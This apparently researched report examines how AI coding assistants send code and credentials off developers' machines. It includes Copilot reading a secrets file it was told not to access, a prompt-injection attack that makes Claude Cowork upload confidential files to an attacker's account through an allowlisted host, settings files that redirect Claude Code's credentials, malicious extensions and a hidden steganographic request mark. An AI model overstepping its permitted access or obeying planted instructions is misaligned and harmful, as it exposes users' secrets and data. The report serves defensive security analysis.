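Their telemetry example is a post about Trae connecting to more than five ByteDance domains while idle. The post is so close to Unit 221B's finding that its writer may have been repeating it. In another post, a Reddit user said a proxy showed that VS Code, with telemetry off, was sending the open file and every other file. The quoted passage does not name the destination. If an AI feature was running, its model requests could have included those files regardless of the telemetry setting. The researchers reproduced one complaint themselves. They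 told Copilot not to access a file of secrets, but it read the file after two rounds of debugging a database connection.

Reddit posts cover only the problems that people notice and choose to write about. Suppose 100,000 developers use a tool that deletes files for 1% of them and sends unwanted telemetry from every machine. All 1,000 developers who lose files notice, but only one developer in a thousand inspects the traffic, so 100 notice the telemetry. If 5% of those who notice a problem post about it, the deletions produce 50 posts and the telemetry produces 5, although the telemetry affects a hundred times as many people. The real sample fits this pattern, since destructive actions such as file deletion make up 28.3% of the security posts.

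Counts can also be too high, since one widely read report can prompt many posts by people who have tested nothing. Akhond and colleagues say that their counts reflect how much people discuss faults, not how often faults occur.

The sample may be incomplete too. To check for missed posts, the researchers read 200 that the language model had rejected and found none that belonged in the study. With no misses in 200 checks, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. The study started from about 1.1 million posts, so at that rate it could have missed some 16,000.

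Six complaints about telemetry therefore aren't evidence that telemetry is rare. In Pye's test, six of the seven tools sent separate telemetry when it was on, and five of them had it on by default.

### Changes since the tests

By the end of 2025, direct captures of network traffic had shown that coding assistants routinely sent source code to remote servers, and that some telemetry could continue after it was turned off. None had shown a tool uploading a repository's entire history. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* reports that a researcher caught Grok Build doing this in July 2026.

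Several of the results are now out of date. The clearest case is Codex, which had no separate telemetry in the version Pye tested. In January 2026 OpenAI changed its code so that its own clients, such as the VS Code extension, would collect analytics unless the user opted out. Analytics stayed off by default for other programs using the same component (OpenAI, *feat(app-server): add an --analytics-default-enabled flag*). By April the command-line version also had analytics on by default in most places, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Governance APIs*. Vaughan describes the analytics as anonymous counts, such as how often users refuse an approval request, with no code, prompts or file paths. Users can turn them off with one entry in the configuration file.

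Codex can also export much more detailed logs, including prompts if the user allows it, to a server the user chooses. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists this export as off by default, but the analytics may still be on.

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation still described Statsig and Sentry in May 2026. But where usage telemetry goes to the main API host, blocking the two telemetry hosts from Pye's test no longer stops all of it.

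According to Zed's 2026 documentation, users can still turn off telemetry from the editor, but they cannot stop Zed's servers from collecting data when they use its hosted AI. Pye did not have time to test a separate programme through which JetBrains, the maker of Junie, collects full conversations and code fragments. JetBrains says this sharing is off by default except on the non-commercial licence for individuals.

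## January to August 2026: Outsiders who collected code through extensions and approved connections

The 2025 captures mostly recorded data that vendors collected for themselves. Between January and August 2026, researchers described several ways outsiders can use the same tools to take code. In some of these cases the vendor had left a security gap, but the data went to someone else. The telemetry switches and privacy policies that can restrain a vendor have no effect on outsiders.

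### Two extensions that worked as advertised

In January 2026 Koi Security, a company that sells screening for software extensions, reported on two AI assistants for VS Code. The Hacker News (2026) lists 1,340,869 installs for "ChatGPT - 中文版" ("Chinese edition"), published by WhenSunset, and 151,751 for ChatMoss, also known as CodeMoss, published by zhukunpeng. Koi counts the total as 1.5 million developers, but some people may have installed both extensions, or installed one on several machines.

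Both extensions answered questions about code and completed lines as the programmer typed. For autocomplete they sent about 20 lines around the cursor to an AI server, which Koi accepts as normal. They also contained identical code that copied files in two other ways:

- Opening a file was enough to trigger a copy. The extension read the whole file, encoded it and passed it to a web page hidden inside the editor, which sent it to servers in China. Every edit set off the same process.
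- The server could also ask for files the developer had not opened. If one of its replies contained a certain command, the extension collected up to 50 files from the project, of any type except images.

The encoding was Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Anyone who can read the decrypted traffic can decode it without a key. The hidden page also loaded four commercial analytics packages that could identify the device and track its user. Koi suggests that the operators may have used the resulting profiles to decide whose files were worth taking.

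The evidence is stronger for the copying of opened files, which happened in normal use without a command from the server, than for the copying that needed one. Koi found the code that responds to the server's command but describes no occasion when the server sent it, so the report doesn't show how many projects had files copied that way.

Cursor and Trae upload whole files for indexing and document it, so uploading whole files is not enough to make a tool spyware. Koi found neither disclosure nor consent in the two extensions, and autocomplete did not need the extra copies. The publishers had the same access as any honest publisher. Datadog Security Labs notes that any VS Code extension can read code and environment variables and run system commands as the current user.

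Datadog also warns that because Microsoft automatically scans new extensions, some developers believe the extensions have been thoroughly vetted. Both extensions were still available from the official marketplace when The Hacker News covered them. Microsoft (2025) had said the previous June that when it finds malware in an extension, it removes the extension from the marketplace, blocks it in VS Code and forces existing copies to uninstall. This protects files a developer opens afterwards but does not recover code the extension has already sent. By that June, Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110.

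Examining the extensions' code or network traffic before installing them could have prevented the theft. The extensions would have seemed safe in a trial run because their features worked, and their reviews and install counts would also have been reassuring. A reviewer can compare the data a feature needs with the data the extension reads. For example, an autocomplete feature that needs 20 lines has no reason to send every file the developer looks at. Companies can limit their staff to extensions they have examined, but they have to re-examine each extension when it updates.

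A firewall that permits only approved hosts might also have helped, since it would normally block aihao123.cn, the one domain Koi lists as a sign of infection. But a company that wanted to use one of these assistants would have had to approve the assistant's servers, and the stolen files may have gone to those same servers.

### An approved domain and the wrong account

Anthropic's servers had the same role in a case involving Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work. Cowork runs the code its model writes inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses which folder the virtual machine can see. Code inside it could contact only the domains on an allowlist. Such lists are partly meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which someone plants malicious instructions where a model will read them.

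Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026, the security company PromptArmor published a way around the list. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrates an attack in which a user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, then adds a document from elsewhere that contains hidden instructions. Without asking the user for approval, Cowork uploads a loan estimate, with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. The demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a second test, with a different malicious document, the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records.

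The allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because Cowork reaches its model through that host. The same host runs a service that stores files in customers' accounts. The API key in the request, a secret string that identifies the customer, determines which account is used. The malicious document supplied the attacker's key, and the allowlist allowed the request because it checked only the host name.

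A permitted destination therefore does not show whose account receives the data. The table compares checking only the host with checking both the host and the account.

| Request from the virtual machine | Host check alone | Host and account check |
|---|---|---|
| A question to the model, with the user's own session token | Allows | Allows |
| A file upload to Anthropic, with the attacker's key | Allows | Blocks |
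| A file upload to a server that is not on the list | Blocks | Blocks |

Anthropic had known about the problem for months. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in October 2025 in claude.ai's code execution feature. *Claude Pirate*, his account on Embrace The Red, explains that the default network setting was "Package managers only", yet the first domain on its list was api.anthropic.com. A single upload could carry up to 30 MB, and the demonstration took the text of a user's previous conversation.

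Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, treating it as a model safety issue. Five days later it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Cowork still had the flaw when it launched. After PromptArmor's article, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

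The eventual fix works much like Rehberger's proposal that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in late May 2026, describes an intercepting proxy inside the virtual machine that reads requests to Anthropic's API. It passes only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's server fetch data itself. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other client.

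Anthropic now regards an entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning it permits every function anyone can reach through that domain. A developer using another company's tool may likewise approve a code host to download libraries, but that host may also accept uploads to any account on it. Some package registries accept new packages at the same address that serves downloads. Rehberger warned that other domains on Claude's default list might allow similar attacks.

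Host allowlists are still worth having. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to send the employee's Amazon credentials to an outside server, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences look for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. Either a firewall that blocked unknown hosts or a sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach would have stopped the upload.

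A more resistant model cannot replace these limits either. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases after an attacker had adapted the attack over 100 attempts. Even at the lower rate, a prompt injection in a file that 10,000 people each opened once would succeed about ten times.

Binding traffic to an account would have stopped PromptArmor's attack, but it protects only traffic that passes through the proxy, and the allowlist is not a complete record of Cowork's destinations. Web search and web fetching in Cowork bypass its network controls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, partly because some of them need to reach programs on the user's computer, and it treats them like any other software the user installs. Cowork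 can also export logs to a company's monitoring system at an address the administrator chooses. Anthropic's documentation says the client does not check that address against the agent's allowlist.

### Settings that travel with a repository

Claude Code's project settings let outsiders change where the client sent its requests. The client reads `.claude/settings.json` from the project folder so that a team can share one configuration. The file is part of the repository, so anyone who can change the repository can change the settings. The file can set environment variables, including `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which determines the server that receives model requests. Companies use this variable to send requests through their own gateway, but an attacker could set it to the address of a hostile server.

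*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report for the security company Check Point, found that the client applied this setting too early. When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, it asks whether they trust the folder. Before that question appeared, the client had already sent several requests containing the developer's API key and, apparently, recent commit messages and file names. Someone who cloned a malicious repository and started Claude Code in it could have their key stolen without agreeing to anything. The thief could also use the key to access files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace on Anthropic's servers.

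Check Point reported the flaw in October 2025. Anthropic changed the client so that it makes no API requests until the user has accepted the prompt. GCVE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability register, lists version 2.0.65 as the first safe one. Donenfeld and Vanunu date the fix to 28 December 2025, while The Hacker News (2026) dates it to January. The Hacker News gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10. Anthropic says in its article on containment that this was one of three reported flaws in which code ran before the user had consented. Anthropic fixed each one by ignoring the project's configuration until the user had accepted the prompt.

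That fix changed the point at which the client applied the setting, but a project could still redirect requests. In *The Repository That Steals Your API Key*, Santilli tested the later version 2.1.7 in its non-interactive mode, which scripts and automated builds use and which shows no trust prompt. The client sent a request of about 59 kilobytes, with the API key in its headers, to a server on Santilli's own machine.

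Anthropic told Santilli that this was "documented and purposeful behavior", and that users were responsible for running the mode only in repositories they trust. Santilli replied that automation is one of the mode's main uses and that one line in a project file could redirect it without anyone's consent.

Anthropic's documentation does contain the warning, and companies with gateways need the setting. But developers who follow the warning have to judge a whole repository, when the danger may be one recent change to it, even if the owner is reputable. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories after hackers planted malware there. According to researchers, the malware would steal credentials when people opened it in tools such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Many developers who followed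 Anthropic's advice would have trusted a repository from Microsoft.

Backslash Security's *Your Claude Code Token Might End Somewhere You Don’t Expect* (2026) extended the finding to ordinary interactive use. In July 2026 Backslash tested six versions of Claude Code, from 2.1.152 to 2.1.220, and all forwarded the user's credential to a custom address. In version 2.1.220, a project file could set that address once the user had trusted the folder.

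The trust prompt gives little protection here because Claude Code records the folder's location but not the contents of its settings. It also extends trust to every folder inside a trusted one. A developer could trust a harmless repository in June, download a routine update in July, and send the next request to an attacker's server without seeing another prompt. If that server replied like the real API, the developer would see no difference on screen.

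Backslash captured the token that Claude Code receives when a user signs in. Anyone with the token can use the models as that user, read the account profile, upload files and open new Claude Code sessions. The token cannot create API keys, so Backslash does not call this an account takeover.

Anthropic rated this report "Informative". Backslash accepts part of Anthropic's reasoning, that attackers who can change the environment variables in a developer's command shell already control the machine and gain little by redirecting a request. A settings file in a repository is different because it reaches the machine through an ordinary update, without any earlier break-in.

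Project settings can also label a developer's requests. A second variable, `ANTHROPIC_CUSTOM_HEADERS`, adds fields to each request's header, which also carries the credential. Santilli, in *The Repository That Tracks Everything You Ask Claude*, showed on version 2.1.12 that a project file could set any label this way and that the client attached it in both interactive and non-interactive mode. Santilli redirected the requests to a local server to read them. Without a redirect, they would go to Anthropic as usual, with the label attached.

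This is a much weaker attack than stealing a credential. The label sends nothing to the attacker, and TLS hides it from others on the network. The attacker would need access to logs along the route, for example through a company's intercepting proxy or an insider, which could then show which requests came from people working on the planted repository. Anthropic told Santilli that the attack fell outside its threat model because the user has to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder and accept a warning. That answer does not cover the non-interactive mode, where no warning appears. Claude Code also added marks to some requests bound for custom endpoints, but Anthropic was responsible for those.

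In November 2026 Anthropic's documentation still listed both variables as supported settings. It said that when a project file set a header affecting credentials or routing, the value followed the client's rules on when project variables take effect. The client completely ignored some other settings if they came from a project. One of these would send detailed logs and traces to another server. Another would relabel the menu of available models, and Anthropic's stated reason for ignoring it was so that "a repository you clone can't relabel the picker". The entry for the base URL had no such exclusion, although redirecting every request is a more serious change than relabelling a menu.

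Distrusting project settings in the same way would have stopped the redirects and the labels. Santilli proposed that Claude Code accept network settings only from the user's own configuration or command shell. Teams that keep their gateway's address in the repository would then have to distribute it another way. Santilli and Backslash also proposed that the client name the new destination and ask the user before sending a credential there, which would let teams keep their shared file. An automated build has nobody to answer a prompt, so the client would have to refuse by default in that case.

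Without such a change, developers can review `.claude/settings.json` as carefully as code, checking especially for environment variables. Backslash also recommends giving automated jobs Anthropic's separate automation token, which has narrower permissions than the one from an ordinary sign-in. A proxy like the one Anthropic built for Cowork would not help if it inspected only requests to Anthropic, because redirected requests go elsewhere. A host allowlist would block redirects to an unfamiliar server, but not to a host the company already permits.

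## March to July 2026: Claude Code's telemetry and its hidden marks

Two other disclosures about Claude Code in 2026 concerned Anthropic's own data collection, rather than attackers redirecting the tool's requests to get data for themselves. In March a packaging mistake exposed the client's source code, including its telemetry code. In June developers found that the client's requests to the model had been carrying hidden information about some users' settings.

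### The source code leak

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The published code is hard to read because Anthropic compresses it, replacing meaningful names with a few letters. Version 2.1.88, published on 30 March, included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. According to *Anthropic epic fail* (jamesheal, 2026), the file was 59.8 MB and contained the complete original source.

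Chaofan Shou noticed the file on 31 March, and other developers copied the code before Anthropic withdrew the package (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). *Inside Claude Code* gives the total as more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed a packaging problem "caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no customer data. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also accidentally left close to 3,000 other files open to the public days earlier.

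Outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak made this much easier because the source code still had its original names and programmers' comments.

### What the telemetry code records

The client records an event for almost every step it takes. Rakutko, in *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*, counted 838 event types after decompiling the program and checking the result against the leaked source. The total is high partly because the client logs each stage of an operation separately. For example, renewing a login token accounts for seven types.

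According to Rakutko's reading, when a developer types "wtf, the login test still fails", the client records the prompt's length and a marker that it was negative, but not the words. When the model asks for a file, the client records separate hashes of the file's path and contents. For a shell command, it records the first word. For each model request, it also records the model's name, the amount of text processed, the response time and the cost.

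Every event also includes details about the user and the machine. openedclaude's *Telemetry, Privacy & Operational Control* lists the operating system, the terminal, the installed package managers, the subscription type, identifiers for the session, account and organisation, and a device identifier that persists between sessions. It also lists a truncated hash (16 hexadecimal digits) of the address of the project's Git repository.

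That hash hides the address only from someone who can't guess it. Anyone who already knows a repository's address can compute the same hash and search for it, so openedclaude calls it pseudonymous rather than anonymous. The hash also reliably identifies a project, because sixteen hexadecimal digits allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and the chance that any two of a million repositories share a hash is about one in 37 million. Hashes of file contents can be matched in the same way, so someone with a copy of a file could check whether a user had worked on exactly that version.

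The negative marker drew the most attention in the press. The client compares each prompt with a fixed pattern of swear words and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". The pattern is crude enough to count a polite request to rename a horrible variable as negative and to miss a furious complaint in German. Kim told Scientific American, in *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, that the signal does not change the model's responses and only shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. A crude pattern can still track that change, since its mistakes should stay fairly constant.

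Anthropic's servers already receive users' swearing in the model request. The telemetry adds a label that is easy to count and to link with an account. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Scientific American that a company can later use such a signal for purposes its users did not expect. The leaked code covers only the client, so it does not show how Anthropic later handles the data.

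About every ten seconds, the client sends a batch of up to 200 events to api.anthropic.com. It also sends a smaller selection to Datadog, a monitoring company. Analysts disagree about how many event types Datadog can receive: zhanghandong gives about 38 in *Observability Engineering*, Rakutko about 44 and openedclaude 64. If an upload to Anthropic fails, the client saves the events on the user's disk and tries again, making up to eight attempts in all, according to zhanghandong. A temporary network block may therefore only delay the telemetry.

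### Safeguards and gaps

Anthropic's programmers built a precaution into the function that records events. It accepts numbers and true-or-false values, but it accepts text only if a programmer labels the text with a type whose name includes the words "I verified this is not code or filepaths". The compiler requires the label but cannot check whether the text contains code or file paths.

Rakutko found that the client sends the first word of a shell command unaltered, so a command such as `./deploy-prod.sh` discloses a script's name. The validation errors it sends can include up to 2,000 characters, and errors from the model API have no length limit, so they may contain parts of a path or command. The client also sends the addresses of MCP servers in plain text, which can reveal the names of a company's internal systems.

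Claude Code sends code in its model requests, both in the main conversation and in the background, so Rakutko's summary that "your code stays local" is true only of the telemetry. Rakutko found 40 kinds of background request, mostly to a smaller model, for jobs such as writing a session's title or compressing a long conversation. Some contain the full conversation. A separate feature for sharing notes within a team uploads whole files to Anthropic, up to 200 files of 250 KB each, or 50 MB in total. It skips files in which it detects a secret.

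Anthropic controls much of this system through server-side flags. They can turn the Datadog channel on for particular users or change the share of each event type that the client reports, from none to all. openedclaude found that a flag could also change the address that receives the events, without a new release. Another flag turns either channel off. zhanghandong points out that the flags have a benefit, because Anthropic could use them to stop an event within minutes if it turned out to contain sensitive data.

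Rakutko was most uneasy about a flag that can turn on "enhanced" telemetry for anyone who has not set the matching option. But the general telemetry switch would still block the data, and only a setting on the user's own machine, not a flag, can make the client log the text of prompts.

The analysts disagree about whether users can opt out. openedclaude says direct customers of Anthropic cannot disable the company's own event logging "while maintaining full product functionality". Rakutko found two environment variables that disable it, and Anthropic documents both. openedclaude's qualification may explain the difference, because turning off telemetry also disables the features that depend on flags. Rakutko also found that the client ignored `DO_NOT_TRACK`, a variable that many command-line tools support. A later version of Anthropic's documentation lists it among the settings that turn off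 satisfaction surveys.

### Code, captures and documentation

The leaked code shows what Claude Code can send, but confirming what it did send requires a traffic capture, and there were few to compare with the leak. The main one was Pye's, from 2025, when the tool still used different analytics services. The other was the brief look at an idle client described earlier.

| Data or destination | In the client's code | In captured traffic | In Anthropic's documentation |
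|---|---|---|---|
| Account and organisation identifiers, subscription type | Yes | Yes, in 2025 | Not itemised |
| Usage events sent to Datadog | Yes, if a flag is on | Yes, from an idle client | The data usage page does not name Datadog |
| Marker for negative prompts | Yes | Not reported | At most, part of "usage patterns" |
| Custom server and MCP addresses | Yes, in plain text | Not reported | Not mentioned |
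| Text of prompts in telemetry | Only if the user turns it on | Not reported | A separate export that the customer sets up |

The Datadog row shows why reading the code is not enough to establish what the client sends. Rakutko describes the Datadog channel as off by default, but the idle client used it. Anthropic may have turned the flag on for that user, or the two versions may have differed.

The last row concerns detailed logs, which can include prompts, that Claude Code can export to a monitoring system the customer runs. Anthropic treats this export as separate from its own telemetry, and the client's debug log labels failures in the two systems differently. A setting that adds prompts to the customer's logs is therefore not evidence that Anthropic collects them as telemetry.

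An earlier version of Anthropic's *Data policies* page said that usage logging "does not include any code or file paths" and named Statsig as the recipient. The leaked code largely matches the claim about logging, apart from script names and pieces of error messages. However, Statsig was not among the services Rakutko found in the client. A later version of the page names Anthropic itself as the recipient.

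Sources disagree about whether Claude Code sends error reports to Sentry, an error-tracking company. Rakutko found no connection to Sentry and wrote that stack traces stay on the machine. Anthropic's documentation describes error reports to Sentry, and Soldani's handbook says they include stack traces. Rakutko may have missed the error-reporting code, or the version examined may not have had it.

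### How the hidden mark worked

The leaked version of Claude Code, which ran to 512,000 lines, almost certainly did not contain the hidden mark. In *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, Vincent Schmalbach (2026) compared several releases and found an ordinary date line in version 2.1.90 and the altered one in 2.1.91. Anthropic released 2.1.91 on 2 April, two days after developers began studying the leak.

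Among the material the client sends with a conversation is a sentence such as "Today's date is 2026-06-30." The developer Thereallo (2026), in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published the code that altered this sentence in version 2.1.196. It worked as follows:

1. The client read `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting for the server that receives model requests. If the setting was empty or pointed to api.anthropic.com, the client wrote the normal sentence and did nothing more.
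2. Otherwise, it took the hostname from the address and read the computer's time zone.
3. It compared the hostname with a list of 147 domains. A match could be exact or a subdomain, and because the first entry was simply `cn`, every address ending in .cn matched.
4. It searched the hostname for any of 11 keywords, such as `deepseek`, `moonshot` and `zhipu`, which are linked to Chinese AI companies.
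5. It chose one of four apostrophes for "Today's", depending on which of the two lists had matched.
6. If the time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, it replaced the hyphens in the date with slashes.

The domain list included large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba. It also included services that appear to sell or relay access to Claude, such as claude-opus.top.

Anthropic disguised both lists by combining each character's number with 91, using an operation called XOR, and then converting the result to Base64. Applying XOR with the same number twice restores the original, so `cn` becomes `85` and a second pass turns `85` back into `cn`. A simple text search will not find the names, but the client contains everything needed to decode them.

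Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes several characters that look like an apostrophe. The table shows how the client used them. Schmalbach produced the first four results by running a reconstruction of the function, and the last two follow from the code.

| Server address | Time zone | Domain match | Keyword match | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
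| Not set | Berlin | Not checked | Not checked | U+0027 | 2026-06-30 |
| proxyai.com | Berlin | Yes | No | U+2019 | 2026-06-30 |
| api.deepseek.com | Berlin | No | Yes | U+02BC | 2026-06-30 |
| deepseek.cn | Shanghai | Yes | Yes | U+02B9 | 2026/06/30 |
| ai.example.com | Shanghai | No | No | U+0027 | 2026/06/30 |
| ai.example.cn | Berlin | Yes | No | U+2019 | 2026-06-30 |

In the fourth row, the address deepseek.cn matches the domain list because it ends in .cn, and it matches a keyword because it contains `deepseek`. Those two matches select U+02B9, the modifier letter prime, and the Shanghai time zone selects slashes. On screen, the sentence still looks like a date with slightly different punctuation.

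With a choice of four apostrophes and two separators, the sentence had 4 × 2 = 8 possible versions, so each request could carry at most log₂(8) = 3 bits. These recorded whether the domain matched, whether a keyword matched, and whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone. Sending more requests added no information, because the answers stayed the same until the user changed a setting. The mark was too small to hold source code, a name or the hostname. But the code that Thereallo published puts the date line in a block that can also include the user's email address in plain text.

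The mark was part of the model request, not the telemetry. The function Thereallo published checks the server address and time zone but not the telemetry setting, so a developer who had turned telemetry off could still have sent the mark.

### Company gateways and marked requests

The last two rows of the table could both be legitimate company gateways. Companies route model requests through their own server to control spending, keep logs or remove secrets. An international company might run a gateway at a .cn address for its Chinese subsidiary. Another might run its gateway in Frankfurt and have an employee whose laptop is set to Shanghai time during a business trip. The client would have added its mark in both cases.

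A keyword could also match an innocent hostname, because the client looked for it anywhere in the name. For example, a team that compares models might name its server `deepseek-test.example.com`. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, as The Decoder notes in *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* (2026), so some marked users may have been breaking its rules. But neither a domain name nor a time zone shows where a person is or whether an employer has authorised the access.

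The mark's reliability depended on what share of custom-server users were resellers, which nobody outside Anthropic knows. Suppose 1,000 organisations use custom servers and 50 of them are resellers. If the check marks 30 of the resellers and a tenth of the other 950 organisations, it marks 125 in total, and 95 of those are not resellers. Anthropic would have needed other evidence before acting on a mark. Thereallo says the feature "mostly punishes" normal developers with unusual setups, but gives no example of anyone losing access because of it.

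Schmalbach found no check for VPNs, services that route a user's internet traffic through another location, although some early accounts had suggested that the client detected them. The client did not look up the machine's public internet address or examine its network connections. A user in Shanghai who connected to Anthropic's normal server through a VPN would have sent an unmarked request.

### Discovery and removal

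The Decoder credits the Reddit user LegitMichel777 with the first public report. Thereallo's analysis followed on 30 June, and Schmalbach checked the same release that day. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained* (2026), the security researcher Adnane Khan confirmed the behaviour in versions 2.1.193, 2.1.195 and 2.1.196 and found the report "verified true in every material particular". ChinaTechNews' *Did Anthropic secretly monitor Chinese Claude Code users?* (2026) also cites a verification report on GitHub that covers those three versions and describes a covert channel in the system prompt.

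Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed on X that the code existed. According to The Decoder, he called it "an experiment we launched in March" that was meant to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's outputs. He said the team had since introduced stronger measures and had been meaning to remove this one. He expected it to be removed in the next day's release.

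Agentpedia calls the phrase "March experiment" unverified because it found no source quoting Anthropic. The Decoder's quotation provides that source, and Belanger (2026), in *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance*, reports the same statement. The March date is still hard to reconcile with Schmalbach's comparison, since the first marked version came out on 2 April. Shihipar may have been dating the experiment from when work on it began.

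Version 2.1.197 appeared early on 1 July. Its public changelog does not mention the mark's removal, according to Agentpedia, and the notes for 2.1.91 had not mentioned its addition. The mark had been in the client for about 90 days.

The claim that Anthropic's servers read the marks is an inference. Thereallo wrote only that Anthropic "probably" processed them on its servers. Schmalbach did not capture live traffic and pointed out that a marked request goes first to the custom server, whose operator can also see the mark. Anthropic receives the mark only if that server forwards the prompt unchanged. If the server passes the request to another company's model, Anthropic may receive nothing. Shihipar's description of the purpose makes little sense unless someone at Anthropic meant to read the marks, so the inference is strong. But the vendor Penligent noted that Anthropic had published no technical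 account of how its servers processed the marks or how long it kept the results.

That Friday, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code at work. In a memo that Belanger quotes from the South China Morning Post, the company said the tool carried "back-door risks". Alibaba also had another reason to avoid the tool, because Anthropic had accused it in June of distilling Claude. The code reported three facts and gave nobody access to the machine, so "back door" is the wrong term. Schmalbach's label, "covert route fingerprinting", is more accurate. Thereallo said it was "not a malicious feature" but a strange choice for a tool that needs its users' trust.

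### Whether detecting abuse required secrecy

Anthropic has not publicly defended the secrecy. In *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, a report for the Chinese developer site CSDN, 屠 (2026) observed that the company neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had told nobody. The obvious defence is that people who abuse a service will avoid any check they know about.

The abuse was real. Agentpedia reports that in February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer. Resellers were also selling subscriptions worth $100 a month for as little as $12, according to a Washington Post finding that Belanger cites.

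A hidden mark could have tied specific accounts to resale, which ordinary telemetry could not do. Rakutko found that the client's telemetry already included the full address of any custom server, in plain text, and zhanghandong found that it also recorded which of several well-known gateway products a user had. But that telemetry goes from the customer's machine to Anthropic, and the customer can turn it off. A reseller's customer sends model requests to the reseller, who forwards them through accounts the reseller controls. A mark inside the prompt could reach Anthropic under one of those accounts. Anthropic has not said that it added the marks to detect resale, but that would explain why the company wanted a second signal.

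The mark did need to be secret for that purpose, because a reseller who knew about it could restore the normal apostrophe and hyphens in every request with a line or two of code.

Thereallo and LegitMichel777 both replied that evasion was trivial anyway. Thereallo lists changing the hostname or time zone, patching the program, or running it inside another one. The check may still have caught some people, because they would have had to know about it before trying to evade it, and it escaped public notice for three months. But a reseller could also have escaped by luck, since a new domain that was not on the list, with no keyword in its name and customers outside China, produced a normal date.

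The stronger reply is that Anthropic put its secret lists and rules in a program that anybody can download and that outsiders had taken apart before. The best-resourced targets, AI companies able to train rival models, were also the best able to find the lists and rules. Rules on Anthropic's own servers would have been much harder to discover, and Anthropic could have kept them secret without altering what its customers' machines sent. Shihipar did not say whether the later, stronger measures work that way.

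Thereallo proposed an openly documented telemetry field instead, announced in the release notes. This would have been honest towards companies with ordinary gateways, but it would probably have caught fewer resellers, who could tell their customers to turn it off. Schmalbach's suggestion would have weakened detection less. Anthropic could have said that prompts sent through custom servers may include routing information for investigating abuse, without publishing the lists or the position of the mark. Some resellers would then have looked for the mark, but companies could have decided whether to accept the practice before sending their work, and a developer who found an odd apostrophe would have had an explanation.

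Anthropic gives this kind of notice about marks in Claude's output. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* tells users that models launched in the European Union from 2 August 2026 will support machine-readable marks, under a code of practice that Anthropic has signed. The comparison is imperfect, because those marks are meant to help people recognise AI-generated text, while a reseller gains by removing the hidden marks in Claude Code. But it shows that a company can tell people a mark exists without making it visible in the text.

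## July 2026: Grok Build's upload of whole repositories

In July 2026, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) reported in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI* that the coding agent Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories. This was far more data than the hidden mark in Claude Code, which carried at most three bits. Grok Build runs in a terminal and is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also goes by SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI.

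### Two channels

cereblab tested version 0.2.93 on a Mac with an ordinary consumer login. The traffic passed through mitmproxy, the intercepting proxy Pye had used. Grok Build accepted the proxy's certificate once the Mac trusted it, so cereblab could log each request's destination, size and outcome, and save its contents.

To match the traffic to particular files, cereblab planted canaries, which are fake secrets that should appear nowhere else. The first tests used a throwaway repository with a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Later tests used two of cereblab's own projects, each with a canary added.

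File contents left the machine through two channels. Model requests carried the files the agent had opened. A separate storage channel carried archives bound for grok-code-session-traces, a Google Cloud storage area named in the client's code.

In one test, Grok Build read the fake secrets and sent them in a model request of 48,070 bytes, with the API key and database password intact. Coding agents normally include whatever they read in requests to the model, as Bolin describes for Codex. In a control test with a prompt to open no files, the canary from the unopened file did not appear in any captured model request.

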